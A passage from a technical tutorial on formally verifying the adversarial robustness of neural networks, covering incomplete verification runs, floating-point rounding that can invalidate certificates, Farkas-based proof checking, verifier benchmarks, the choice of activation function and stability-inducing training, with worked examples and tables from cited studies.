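Suppose a user verifies 100 test inputs with a limit of 300 seconds each. The verifier certifies 62, finds counterexamples for 25 and runs out of time on 13. The true robust accuracy on this test set is therefore between 62% (if all 13 are vulnerable) and 75% (if all 13 are robust). The report should give both numbers, along with ε, the time limit and the hardware.

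Leaving out the 13 unfinished runs would give a robust fraction of 62/87, or 71%. This assumes that those 13 inputs are robust as often as the other 87, but runs tend to remain unfinished because the input's smallest margin is close to zero, so we don't know whether these inputs are robust.

The report also has to state how it counts inputs that the network misclassifies even when unperturbed. Here they are among the 25 refuted inputs. If there were five and the user excluded them, the same runs would give a range of 65% to 79%. With only 100 inputs, the certified share could also easily be ten percentage points higher or lower on another random sample.

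Unfinished runs can change which of two networks looks better. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained for robustness, each verified by α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the unfinished share to the certified share gives the highest possible robust accuracy:

| Data and ε | Network | Certified | Unfinished | Robust accuracy lies between |
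|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0% and 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3% and 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5% and 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6% and 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8% and 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4% and 32.4% |

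The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the verifier has not established which network in each pair is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network's true robust accuracy could be two points higher.

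## Checking that the certificate holds for the network as it runs

A "robust" verdict usually applies to an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds every result, the solver behind the verdict also rounds, and the file the solver read may not fully describe the deployed program. Any of these can make the verdict wrong. Earlier work showed that numerical errors alone can make even a complete verifier give a wrong verdict.

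### Rounding in the network

Mainstream libraries default to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Every operation rounds its result to fit, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

To see the effect, return to the example network with ε = 0.5. Add B = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 to z1 and subtract B again after the ReLU. With real numbers this changes nothing, because z1 is never negative on the box, and the minimum margin stays at 0.25. But just above 2²⁴, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. At the allowed input (1.5, 0.5), the computed margin depends on the order of operations:

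- If the program computes x1 − x2 = 1 first, adding B gives 16,777,217, which rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting B leaves 0, and the margin is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75.
- If the program adds B to x1 first, the sum 16,777,217.5 rounds to 16,777,218. Subtracting x2 = 0.5 gives 16,777,217.5 again, with the same rounding. Subtracting B leaves 2, and the margin is 1.25.

The user may not know the order in which the system adds numbers. *TAO* (2025) notes that results on deployed systems vary with this order, the merging of several operations into one, and the scheduling of parallel work.

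Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used large biases in the same way to attack a Lipschitz certifier on trained networks. The certifier bounds how fast the margin can change and certifies an input if its margin exceeds that rate times the radius. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and a compensating bias to the output layer. The network's accuracy was still 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, a search found an ordinary 8-bit image within that radius that the running network classified differently. After similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, proved false.

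On the original networks, the same search found no false certificates at the standard radii. Failures existed at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. This is only partly reassuring for exact verification, because a Lipschitz certifier overestimates how much the margin can fall, which leaves some slack to absorb rounding. An exact verifier certifies an input even if its minimum margin is 10⁻⁹.

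### Tolerances in the solver

The leak described earlier for a ReLU with a large M also affects gates, because the solver accepts a 0/1 variable that is slightly off 0 or 1. With an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and M = 10⁴, the solver treats a gate with δ = 10⁻⁵ as closed, but the constraint p ≤ M·δ still lets the gated output p reach 0.1.

If the margin is 0.05 − p, its true value with the gate closed is 0.05, but the solver can report −0.05. The leak is the tolerance multiplied by M, so tighter bounds reduce it. If the signal never exceeds 3 and the encoding uses 3 in place of M, the leak is at most 0.00003 and the reported margin stays positive.

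Such a leak only adds behaviours, so by itself it causes false counterexamples but not false proofs. A false proof can arise when the solver rounds a lower bound upwards and discards a branch that contains a real counterexample. Tsao and Talbot warn in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that even verifiers that round carefully may lose soundness when they call a MILP solver. Users can reduce the risk by requiring the proven lower bound to exceed a threshold well above the tolerances. The margin of the best solution found can't replace the proven bound in this check, because it is only an upper bound on the minimum.

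### Why hard gates are more exposed

An error of η in a ReLU's pre-activation changes its output by at most η, but the same error in a gate's pre-activation can add or remove the whole signal.

Let r be the 64-bit number closest to 1/3, which is slightly below 1/3. Set ε = r in the example and use the margin

m = ReLU(z1) − 1[3·x2 − 1 ≥ 0]·x1 + 0.25.

Since x2 is at most r, 3·x2 is at most 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴. In exact arithmetic the gate never opens, and the margin is at least 0.58. In 64-bit arithmetic, 3·r rounds to exactly 1, so the gate opens at (1, r). The rounding error of about 6·10⁻¹⁷ lowers the margin there by 1, to −0.08. Many processors can also multiply and subtract in one step with a single rounding. The pre-activation is then −2⁻⁵⁴ and the gate stays closed, so whether this network is robust can depend on a compiler setting.

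One remedy is to allow both gate states within a band around the threshold. If η bounds the error in the pre-activation g, these two constraints replace the ones that tied δ to g:

- g ≥ l_g·(1 − δ) − η·δ
- g ≤ u_g·δ + η·(1 − δ)

An open gate now requires only g ≥ −η, and a closed gate requires only g ≤ η. For a sum of n products, a standard worst-case bound on the error is about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. This bound holds for any order of addition, provided nothing overflows or becomes too small to represent accurately. If a gate has 784 inputs and the absolute values of its products sum to 50, η is about 0.002. Gates in later layers need a larger η because they inherit errors from earlier layers, and η should also cover the solver's tolerance.

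The band makes verification slower because a gate is stable only if its whole range lies outside the band, so more gates need 0/1 variables. It also makes verification incomplete because the margin must be positive for both gate states inside the band, although the running network uses only one. In the example, the solver would return an input near (1, r) with a margin of −0.08. This input is a real counterexample if the processor rounds twice, but it may be a false alarm if the processor rounds once.

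Binarized networks mostly avoid rounding error. After the first layer they add only whole numbers, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is exact for whole-number totals up to 2²⁴.

### Errors in translating the model

Verifiers usually read the network from an ONNX file, a standard exchange format. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains that these files lack the implementation details needed to reason about rounding. The few studies that account for rounding usually write the network as a C program and apply software verification to it.

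Translation can also cause much larger errors. The exported file may use the tanh approximation of GELU where the deployed program uses the exact function, or a gate whose input is exactly zero may be open in one and closed in the other. If the deployed program rescales pixels before they reach the network, ε may be in the wrong units. Comparing the outputs of both versions on many inputs, including some close to gate thresholds, finds many such errors but cannot prove that none remain.

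### Replaying counterexamples and controlling rounding

To check a counterexample, the user runs it through the deployed program, on the hardware and with the settings it will use. For images, the user must first round the pixel values to the 8-bit levels the system can receive. If the violation disappears, the mathematical claim is still false, but this input is not a usable attack.

A robustness proof has to account for rounding error. With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. In a forward pass, the range also contains the network's own rounded result if the network uses the same precision and order of operations. If the network uses a different order, its result can fall outside the range.

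Tsao and Talbot point out that the verifier PyRAT rounds outward only on CPUs, because the library it uses on GPUs offers no control over rounding. Their solver, JET, rounds outward on GPUs and splits ranges instead of calling a MILP solver. They describe their results as preliminary.

Exact fractions remove rounding from the verifier. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a Lipschitz certifier that uses them and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. This is the certifier that Murray later attacked with large biases. Its own arithmetic was exact, but its proof assumed that the network's was too. The researchers also found faults in an earlier certifier by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubling those in the next, which leaves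 the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The earlier certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

### Proof certificates

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program checks. For linear constraints, this proof rests on Farkas' lemma. Let A·v ≤ b be a list of linear inequalities in the unknowns v. The lemma states that the list has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 such that

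yᵀ·A = 0 and yᵀ·b < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its entry in y and adding the results cancels every unknown and leaves the impossible statement that 0 is at most a negative number.

The original example with ε = 0.5 needs one such certificate for each sign of z2. Each branch assumes that the margin is zero or negative:

| Branch | Inequalities | Multipliers | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
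| z2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ −1/4; −x1 ≤ −1/2; x2 ≤ 1/2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −1/4 |
| z2 ≥ 0 | −2·x2 ≤ −5/4; x2 ≤ 1/2 | 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −1/4 |

In the second row, −2·x2 + 2·x2 is 0 and −5/4 + 2·(1/2) is −1/4, so the inequalities contradict each other. The two branches cover every input in the box, so these five multipliers prove robustness. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a checker that tests the same three conditions in exact fractions: no multiplier is negative, the unknowns cancel, and the right-hand side is negative. It also proves that a certificate with d unknowns needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers.

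Each branch fixes the states of its units, so signals that leak through a solver's integrality tolerance can't affect a checked proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate for a full run as a tree that has the same splits as the verifier's search, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) stores each certificate with the unit states under which it holds, so a checker can also confirm a cut learned from a closed branch.

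The checker itself might contain errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run the programs it reasons about. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the original constraints have no solution. Marabou uses a form of Farkas' lemma that includes limits on every variable, so the unknowns do not have to cancel exactly. If the multiplier 2 above became 1.99, the sum would be −0.01·x2 ≤ −0.255, which is still impossible for any x2 in the box.

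The Imandra checker accepted all 456 proofs tested, which came from a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and robot controllers with 32. It averaged about 25 seconds per proof, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for Marabou to find the proof and at most 0.03 seconds for Marabou's own unverified checker. These networks are tiny, and Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs of 5 MB or more. The theorem covers only the constraints the checker receives, interpreted in real arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the network or errors in translation.

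### Proofs about the floating-point network

To avoid the false certificates, Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs, both at the original input and throughout the perturbation set. The margin must then exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus this rounding bound. Murray proved the theory in the Rocq theorem prover, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The program takes milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted, and certified accuracy fell only slightly except on CIFAR-10.

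An exact verifier could use the same idea by requiring the minimum margin to exceed the rounding bound. In the example with B added, rounding moves the margin by 1 at (1.5, 0.5). Any valid bound is at least 1, so a minimum margin of 0.25 no longer proves robustness. Murray's theory requires continuous activations, so hard gates would also need the band described above. The theory also excludes sigmoid and tanh, because software rounds when it computes them.

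Murray's discussion of related work names one MILP verifier that is sound for floating-point networks, FMIPVerify. The only public floating-point-sound verifier Murray knows to work on networks of comparable size is ERAN, which uses bound propagation. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Sound floating-point MILP therefore does not yet look practical at that size.

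### Testing verifiers on networks known to be robust

Ordinary benchmarks rarely include known correct answers. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks with a separate proof of robustness. One of their nine constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that cannot both be off. For example, the pre-activations 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x always sum to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. But each can be negative for x in [−1, 1], so a relaxation that treats them separately allows both outputs to be zero.

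Three other constructions also use fully connected ReLU networks:

- The opening layers map the whole box to a single point, and a network of any depth follows.
- The margin is concave, so its minimum lies at a corner of the box.
- A MILP solver finds the radius at which the network stops being robust, and the test uses a slightly smaller one.

The remaining five cover convolutional networks whose layers shrink any perturbation, convolutional networks with paired biases, two kinds of attention, and polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each and no graphics processor:

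| Verifier | Certified | False "not robust" | Unfinished | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 (86%) | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 (84%) | 2 (0.9%) | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 (71%) | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 (54%) | 5 (2.2%) | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 (45%) | 1 (0.4%) | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false verdicts to numerical tolerances. For example, several tools failed when the radius was 0.999 times the computed limit. That limit came from a MILP solver that has its own tolerances, so the labels for radii closest to it are less certain than those with a pen-and-paper proof. The labels for the polynomial networks are also less certain, because they rely on a numerical search from 50 random starting points that found no class boundary inside the box.

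Since all 225 instances are meant to be robust, the table can't reveal a false proof of robustness, which is the more dangerous error. Troxell and colleagues found one in a separate test on vulnerable networks. A tool they do not name checked the competing classes in turn during an early MILP step but returned only the result for the last. If an earlier class had a counterexample and the last did not, the tool could report "robust". Its developers have since fixed the fault. A checker that required a certificate for every competing class would have rejected the proof, but exact arithmetic would not have prevented the error.

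## Choosing the activation to train with

The activation affects which encodings are available, how many units are unstable, and what function the network learns. An activation that improves one of these can make another worse.

A good encoding is of little use if the learned function is not robust. Changing the constant in the example network from 0.25 to −0.25 would leave the encoding with the same variables and constraints, and the solver would finish just as quickly. But the minimum margin would be −0.25, and the solver would return a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.5).

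*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) reports results for a ResNet-18 with ReLUs on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network classified 92.9% of the test images correctly, but attacks with ε = 0.031 reduced this to 0.0%. Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy to 83.5% and raised the accuracy under the strongest attack to 43.6%. A verifier would encode both networks in the same way, but it could certify practically no images for the ordinarily trained one.

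### Where the activation bends

The choice of activation changes which units are unstable. ReLU and leaky ReLU bend at 0, and hard tanh bends at −1 and 1. In the example network, where z1 lies in [0, 2] and z2 in [−1, 1], only the second unit is unstable with ReLU. With hard tanh, the second unit stays on the middle piece, and the first is unstable because the range of z1 extends to both sides of 1.

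Leaky ReLU leaves the second unit unstable but bends less sharply. With a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, the largest error of the triangle relaxation falls by a tenth, and the relaxed minimum margin in the example rises from −0.25 to −0.20. But a leaky unit whose input is always negative still passes on a tenth of its signal, so the encoding has to keep it, whereas a ReLU that is always off drops out of the encoding and blocks the perturbation completely.

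GELU and sigmoid are curved everywhere, so both need bounding lines. Far from zero, these lines add little error. For z between 3 and 4, for example, GELU(z) differs from z by at most 0.004.

These comparisons keep the weights fixed. Training with a different activation produces different weights and pre-activation ranges, so the user has to count the unstable units again after training.

### Training with a smooth gate and then hardening it

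In GELU, the Gaussian distribution function Φ is the smooth gate. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, add a hardness parameter λ ≥ 1 and use the activation x·Φ(λx). At λ = 1 this is GELU, and as λ grows it approaches ReLU. Their aim is to train with a smooth activation and end with a ReLU network, which existing verifiers and other tools can handle:

1. **Smooth phase.** For the first quarter of training, the network learns one λ per layer together with its weights.
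2. **Hardening.** Over the remaining epochs, a fixed schedule raises every λ linearly to 160 while the weights continue to adapt.
3. **Replacement.** The researchers take the checkpoint with the best validation score, replace every λ-GELU with ReLU and measure the score again without further training.

To keep λ above 1, they write it as 1 + ln(1 + exp(s/t)) and let training adjust s. The constant t controls how strongly λ responds to s. Learning λ is difficult because the activation's derivative with respect to λ, x²·φ(λx), where φ is the Gaussian density, shrinks quickly as λ grows. At x = 1 it falls from 0.24 for λ = 1 to about 0.0001 for λ = 4, so training hardly changes a gate once it is sharp. They therefore chose a small t of 0.1 and gave s a learning rate nine times that of the weights.

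Even so, the learned gates stayed soft without the hardening schedule. The average λ was between 1.2 and 3.4 on the image models and between 1.0 and 1.2 on the language model GPT-2, so the network needs the schedule to get close to ReLU. The schedule's target is λ = 160 because the area between the smooth gate and a hard one, about 0.8/λ, is then 0.005, the tolerance that Pérez-Corral and colleagues chose.

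The table shows validation accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Arrows point from the accuracy before the replacement to the accuracy after it.

| Data and model | Trained with ReLU | GELU → ReLU | Hardened λ-GELU → ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), 4-layer network | 86 | 85 → 80 | 81 → 81 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), 4-layer network | 86 | 86 → 83 | 86 → 85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95 | 95 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
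| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 73 | 74 → 67 | 74 → 72 |
| TinyImageNet, small vision transformer | 71 | 71 → 68 | 71 → 72 |

Replacing the activation directly lowers performance by three to seven percentage points, and hardening the network first limits the drop to two at most. On the Adult data, however, the hardened network was already four points worse than the GELU network before the replacement.

The column for networks trained with ReLU from the start matters more to a user who plans to verify. These networks were at least as accurate as the hardened and replaced ones, except on TinyImageNet, where they were one point behind. On these tasks the user could have skipped the procedure and trained with ReLU. The case for GELU was much stronger on GPT-2, where it reached a perplexity of 28.5 compared with 30.5 for ReLU (lower is better). But the replacement made that model much worse, with or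 without hardening, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues left those results out of their table.

They name verification as one motive but did not run a verifier. They also didn't train for robustness, so the resulting ReLU networks are probably about as fragile as the ordinary ResNet-18 described above. Because they select the checkpoint by validation score, it may come from an epoch when λ was still well below 160.

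### Transferring a certificate from ReLU to GELU

A certificate for the ReLU network may still be useful when the deployed program runs the λ-GELU version, if the two activations are close enough.

For positive x, ReLU(x) − x·Φ(λx) equals x·(1 − Φ(λx)). For negative x, ReLU outputs zero and the difference is −x·Φ(λx). The Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so both expressions equal |x|·Φ(−λ|x|). With t = λ|x|, this becomes t·Φ(−t)/λ. The product t·Φ(−t) is largest at about t = 0.75, where it is 0.17. Therefore

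0 ≤ ReLU(x) − x·Φ(λx) ≤ 0.17/λ.

In the example network, the ReLU margin is at least 0.25. Replacing the first ReLU with GELU lowers the margin by at most 0.17. Replacing the second cannot lower it, because GELU never exceeds ReLU and the margin subtracts that unit's output. The GELU margin is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08, so the certificate also holds for the GELU network. This bound is loose, since the true minimum for GELU is 0.25, as shown earlier. If we used only the size of the error and not its sign, the bound would be 0.25 − 0.34 = −0.09, which is too low to certify robustness. At λ = 160, the margin is at least 0.249.

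In deeper networks, the errors of one layer enter the next. Let A be the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit. If the outputs of one layer differ by at most e between the two networks, the pre-activations of the next layer differ by at most A·e. ReLU doesn't enlarge this difference, and the change of activation adds at most 0.17/λ. The new limit is

A·e + 0.17/λ.

The margin then multiplies the last hidden layer's error by the sum of its own absolute weights. If that sum and A are both 10, which 250 weights of average size 0.04 would produce, the limits on the change in the margin are:

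| Hidden layers | λ = 1 | λ = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 189 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1,889 | 11.8 |

Even at λ = 160, a ReLU margin of 0.25 is enough for two hidden layers but not for three. A certificate has to cover the worst allowed input, but the difference between the networks is usually far smaller than in that case, since at this λ the activations differ by less than 0.00002 once a pre-activation is more than 0.02 from zero.

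The user can do better by including the error in the encoding. Each unit keeps its exact ReLU output r and gets a new variable y for the λ-GELU output, with r − 0.17/λ ≤ y ≤ r. The pre-activation ranges must also allow for errors from earlier layers. A "robust" verdict then covers both the ReLU and λ-GELU networks, because the constraint always allows y = r. As with any relaxation, the user has to check a counterexample on the network in question. Without such an encoding or a transfer bound, a certificate applies only to the network that the verifier encoded.

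This approach relies on the signal also being the gate's input, so the signal is close to zero where the smooth and hard gates disagree. When a smooth gate Φ(λg) scales a separate signal v, v can be large where the gates disagree. At g = 0 the smooth gate is 0.5 for every λ, while the hard gate is 0 or 1, so the outputs differ by half of v. If v can reach 1.5, as x1 does in the example, the difference can be 0.75. Increasing λ narrows the band of inputs where the two networks disagree, but an adversary can still choose an input inside it.

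### Step activations and substitute gradients

Gradient descent cannot train directly through a step activation or a hard gate. A common remedy is to compute the real step on the forward pass and use the derivative of a smooth curve on the backward pass. The outputs during training then already come from the network with the real step. The smooth curve affects only the weight updates, so the verifier should ignore it.

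Other developers train with a smooth curve in both the forward and backward passes and switch to steps at the end, as with the DLGN gates described earlier. The switch can make a robust network vulnerable. Suppose a step unit has pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1.99 and the margin is 0.6 minus the unit's output. On the example box, the pre-activation reaches its maximum of 0.01 at the corner (1.5, 0.5). With the sigmoid σ(10z) in place of the step, the output there is 0.525 and the margin is 0.075, its smallest value on the box, so the smooth network is robust. The hard network outputs 1 at that corner and has a margin of −0.4, so a robustness certificate for the smooth network would be wrong for the deployed hard network.

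Attackers also use substitute gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, backward pass differentiable approximation, as a standard tool against networks with parts that have no useful derivative.

### k-winners-take-all as a defence

Xiao and colleagues expected their proposed network to resist even this method. They replaced every ReLU layer with k-winners-take-all, the top-k mask encoded earlier, and usually kept the largest 10% or 20% of the signals. When two signals swap places at the cut-off, one drops out and the other enters, which makes the output jump. They described the goal as making adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

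They argued on theoretical grounds that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost certainly changes the set of winners, so an attacker following the gradient keeps running into jumps. They argued, also on theoretical grounds, that training is much less affected, because different training inputs tend to activate different sets of units and a small weight update changes the winners for only a few inputs. They also argued that an attack using a smooth substitute would fail, because the substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer.

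Only the activation changed across the experiments; the ResNet-18 layout, the training method and the set of attacks stayed the same. The table shows accuracy in percent for ReLU and for a mask that keeps 10% of the signals. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ε was 0.047.

| Data and training | Activation | No attack | Strongest attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
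| CIFAR-10, ordinary | k-winners | 89.3 | 13.1 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | k-winners | 78.9 | 50.7 | 73.4 |
| SVHN, adversarial | ReLU | 84.2 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
| SVHN, adversarial | k-winners | 79.9 | 56.9 | 76.1 |

The transfer attack computes its images on a different network, so the jumps cannot spoil its gradients. With adversarial training, the mask's advantage under the strongest attack is 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on SVHN. Under the transfer attack, it shrinks to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and disappears on SVHN. This already suggested that much of the gain came from the jumps spoiling the attacks' gradients. The evidence was limited, because transfer attacks are weak and the mask kept a large advantage under the transfer attack after ordinary training.

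Tramèr and colleagues then designed attacks for thirteen published defences, including k-winners-take-all, and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the original claim. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), their attack on k-winners-take-all used 400 iterations of gradient descent, with averaging to estimate the gradient more accurately.

A one-input function shows why averaging helps. Let x range from 0 to 0.5, starting from 0.25, and let the margin be

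m = 0.35 + x − 0.2·⌊10x⌋,

where ⌊10x⌋ is 10x rounded down. Between jumps the margin rises with slope 1, so gradient descent in small steps moves left, towards x = 0, where the margin is 0.35. But each jump lowers the margin by 0.2, so over any distance of 0.2 it falls by 0.2 overall. An attack that averages over this distance moves right and finds negative margins from x = 0.4 onwards.

Adversarial training does not fix the problem if it uses the same weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network trained with an attack that does not reliably find adversarial examples will not resist stronger attacks. They found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

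The failure of a gradient attack is weak evidence that a discontinuous network is robust. An exact verifier can encode ⌊10x⌋ as a staircase and find the minimum of −0.15 at x = 0.5, whatever the gradients are. But if small input changes often alter the set of winners, many mask entries are unstable, and the verifier has more cases to examine. The gradient attack that many verifiers run first also finds fewer counterexamples. Many verification runs on such a network are therefore likely to remain unfinished.

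### Comparing activations under the same verifier

To find out which activation produces the most certifiable networks, researchers would have to change the activation and keep everything else the same. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, came fairly close to this on MNIST. They used the same layouts, ten epochs of training and the same bounding method for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan, although they tuned the training settings for accuracy. The table gives the average ε up to which the method certified an image:

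| Network | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer convolutional | 0.0237 | 0.0841 | 0.0124 | 0.0109 |
| LeNet (small convolutional) | 0.0120 | 0.0124 | 0.0170 | 0.0153 |
| 7-layer with pooling | 0.0079 | – | 0.0085 | 0.0079 |
| Residual, 3 blocks | 0.0202 | 0.0042 | 0.0058 | 0.0048 |

No activation has the largest certified radius on every network. Sigmoid has by far the largest on the 8-layer network and the smallest on the residual one. Boopathy and colleagues left out the 7-layer sigmoid network because its accuracy was poor. This is a reason to be cautious about the other sigmoid results, since a network whose scores barely change with the input can have a large certified radius and still classify badly.

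This evidence is weak because each average covers ten images and the networks were not trained for robustness. The bounding method is also incomplete, so a small certified radius may mean that the network is fragile or that the bounds are loose. On a ReLU network with only two layers of 20 units, the same method certified an average ε of 0.037, while the exact verifier Reluplex found the true limit to be 0.083. An error of that size could reverse several of the rankings in the table. The table also omits leaky ReLU, hard tanh and GELU.

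The newer GenBaB results don't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues tested each network only on its own hard cases, so their results can't be used to rank sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU.

Training methods that improve robustness can work with activations other than ReLU. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, replaced every ReLU in a residual network with SoftPlus, a smooth version of it. Losses based on interval bounds still prevented catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with several steps. In this experiment they measured accuracy under attack, not how many images a verifier could certify.

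A better comparison would use the same data, network layout, ε, training loss, tuning effort and test images for each activation. It would report ordinary accuracy, accuracy under a strong attack, the certified share of images and the number of unstable units. If accuracy under attack and the certified share are both low, the learned function is fragile. If only the certified share is low, the verifier may be failing to certify images on which the network is robust.

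There is little evidence that any activation makes networks more robust, so it is better to choose one based on the encoding available for it. A user who needs exact certificates should start with ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation and switch only if it reduces accuracy too much. The effect of adversarial training on the ResNet-18 above suggests that more effort should go into the training method than into the choice of activation.

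## Choosing weights and structure that keep the encoding solvable

Training determines how many units are unstable, so two networks with the same layout and activation can take very different times to verify. A developer can add terms to the training loss that favour easily verified weights, or choose a structure whose encoding contains fewer or simpler decisions. Most of these choices reduce accuracy somewhat.

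### A loss that makes ReLUs stable

The limits l and u of a stable ReLU have the same sign, so l·u is positive. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, turned this into a training objective. (This is not the group behind k-winners-take-all.) They add a penalty for every ReLU to the loss:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product of the signs of l and u would identify the stable units exactly, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't optimize it. The tanh version is close to −1 for a clearly stable unit and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one.

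For a unit in the first layer, the limits l and u are c − ε‖w‖₁ and c + ε‖w‖₁, where c is the pre-activation at the original input. Their product is c² − ε²‖w‖₁², so training can lower the penalty by moving c away from zero or by shrinking the weights. The penalty has little effect on extremely unstable units because tanh is almost flat at large negative values. For example, limits of −3 and 3 make 1 + l·u equal to −8.

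The second unit of the example network has limits −1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0. Lowering its bias from −1 to −2 changes the limits to −2 and 0 and the penalty to −0.76. The unit is then always off, and the margin is at least 0.25. Raising the bias to 0 gives limits of 0 and 2 and the same penalty, but the unit is then always on, and the margin becomes 0.25 − 2·x2, with a minimum of −0.75. Because stability alone does not ensure robustness, Xiao and colleagues combine the penalty with adversarial training.

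They compute l and u by interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. These ranges are never too narrow, so the penalty applies to every unstable unit, along with some stable ones. On smaller networks they use a tighter version in which signals shared by always-on ReLUs can cancel.

The table shows how each addition to training changed an MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier had 120 seconds per image, except in the first row, where it had an hour per image and ran on only 100 images.

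| Training | Accuracy | Certified | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

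The third row sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. This hardly changes the number of unstable units but nearly halves the solving time, because the linear programs contain fewer terms. The fourth row replaces a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and with the identity if fewer than 10% leave it inactive.

The stability loss mostly made the network faster to verify, and there was little sign that it changed the network's robustness. For the network trained without the loss, the verifier certified 91.58% of the images and found counterexamples for 5.55%, so the true robust accuracy was between 91.58% and 94.45%. With the loss, it was between 94.33% and 94.38%.

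On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the loss reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images certified robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Counterexamples show that at most 22.7% of the images can be robust on the new network, compared with at most 31.3% on the old one, so the old network may have been more robust.

### Certified training in 2026

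Certified training puts a verifier's bound directly into the loss. With one competing class, the usual classification loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)) for a margin m. In the original example network this takes three values:

- 0.25 at the unperturbed input, where m is 1.25
- 0.58 at the worst allowed input, where m is 0.25
- 1.14 for the interval bound, where m is −0.75

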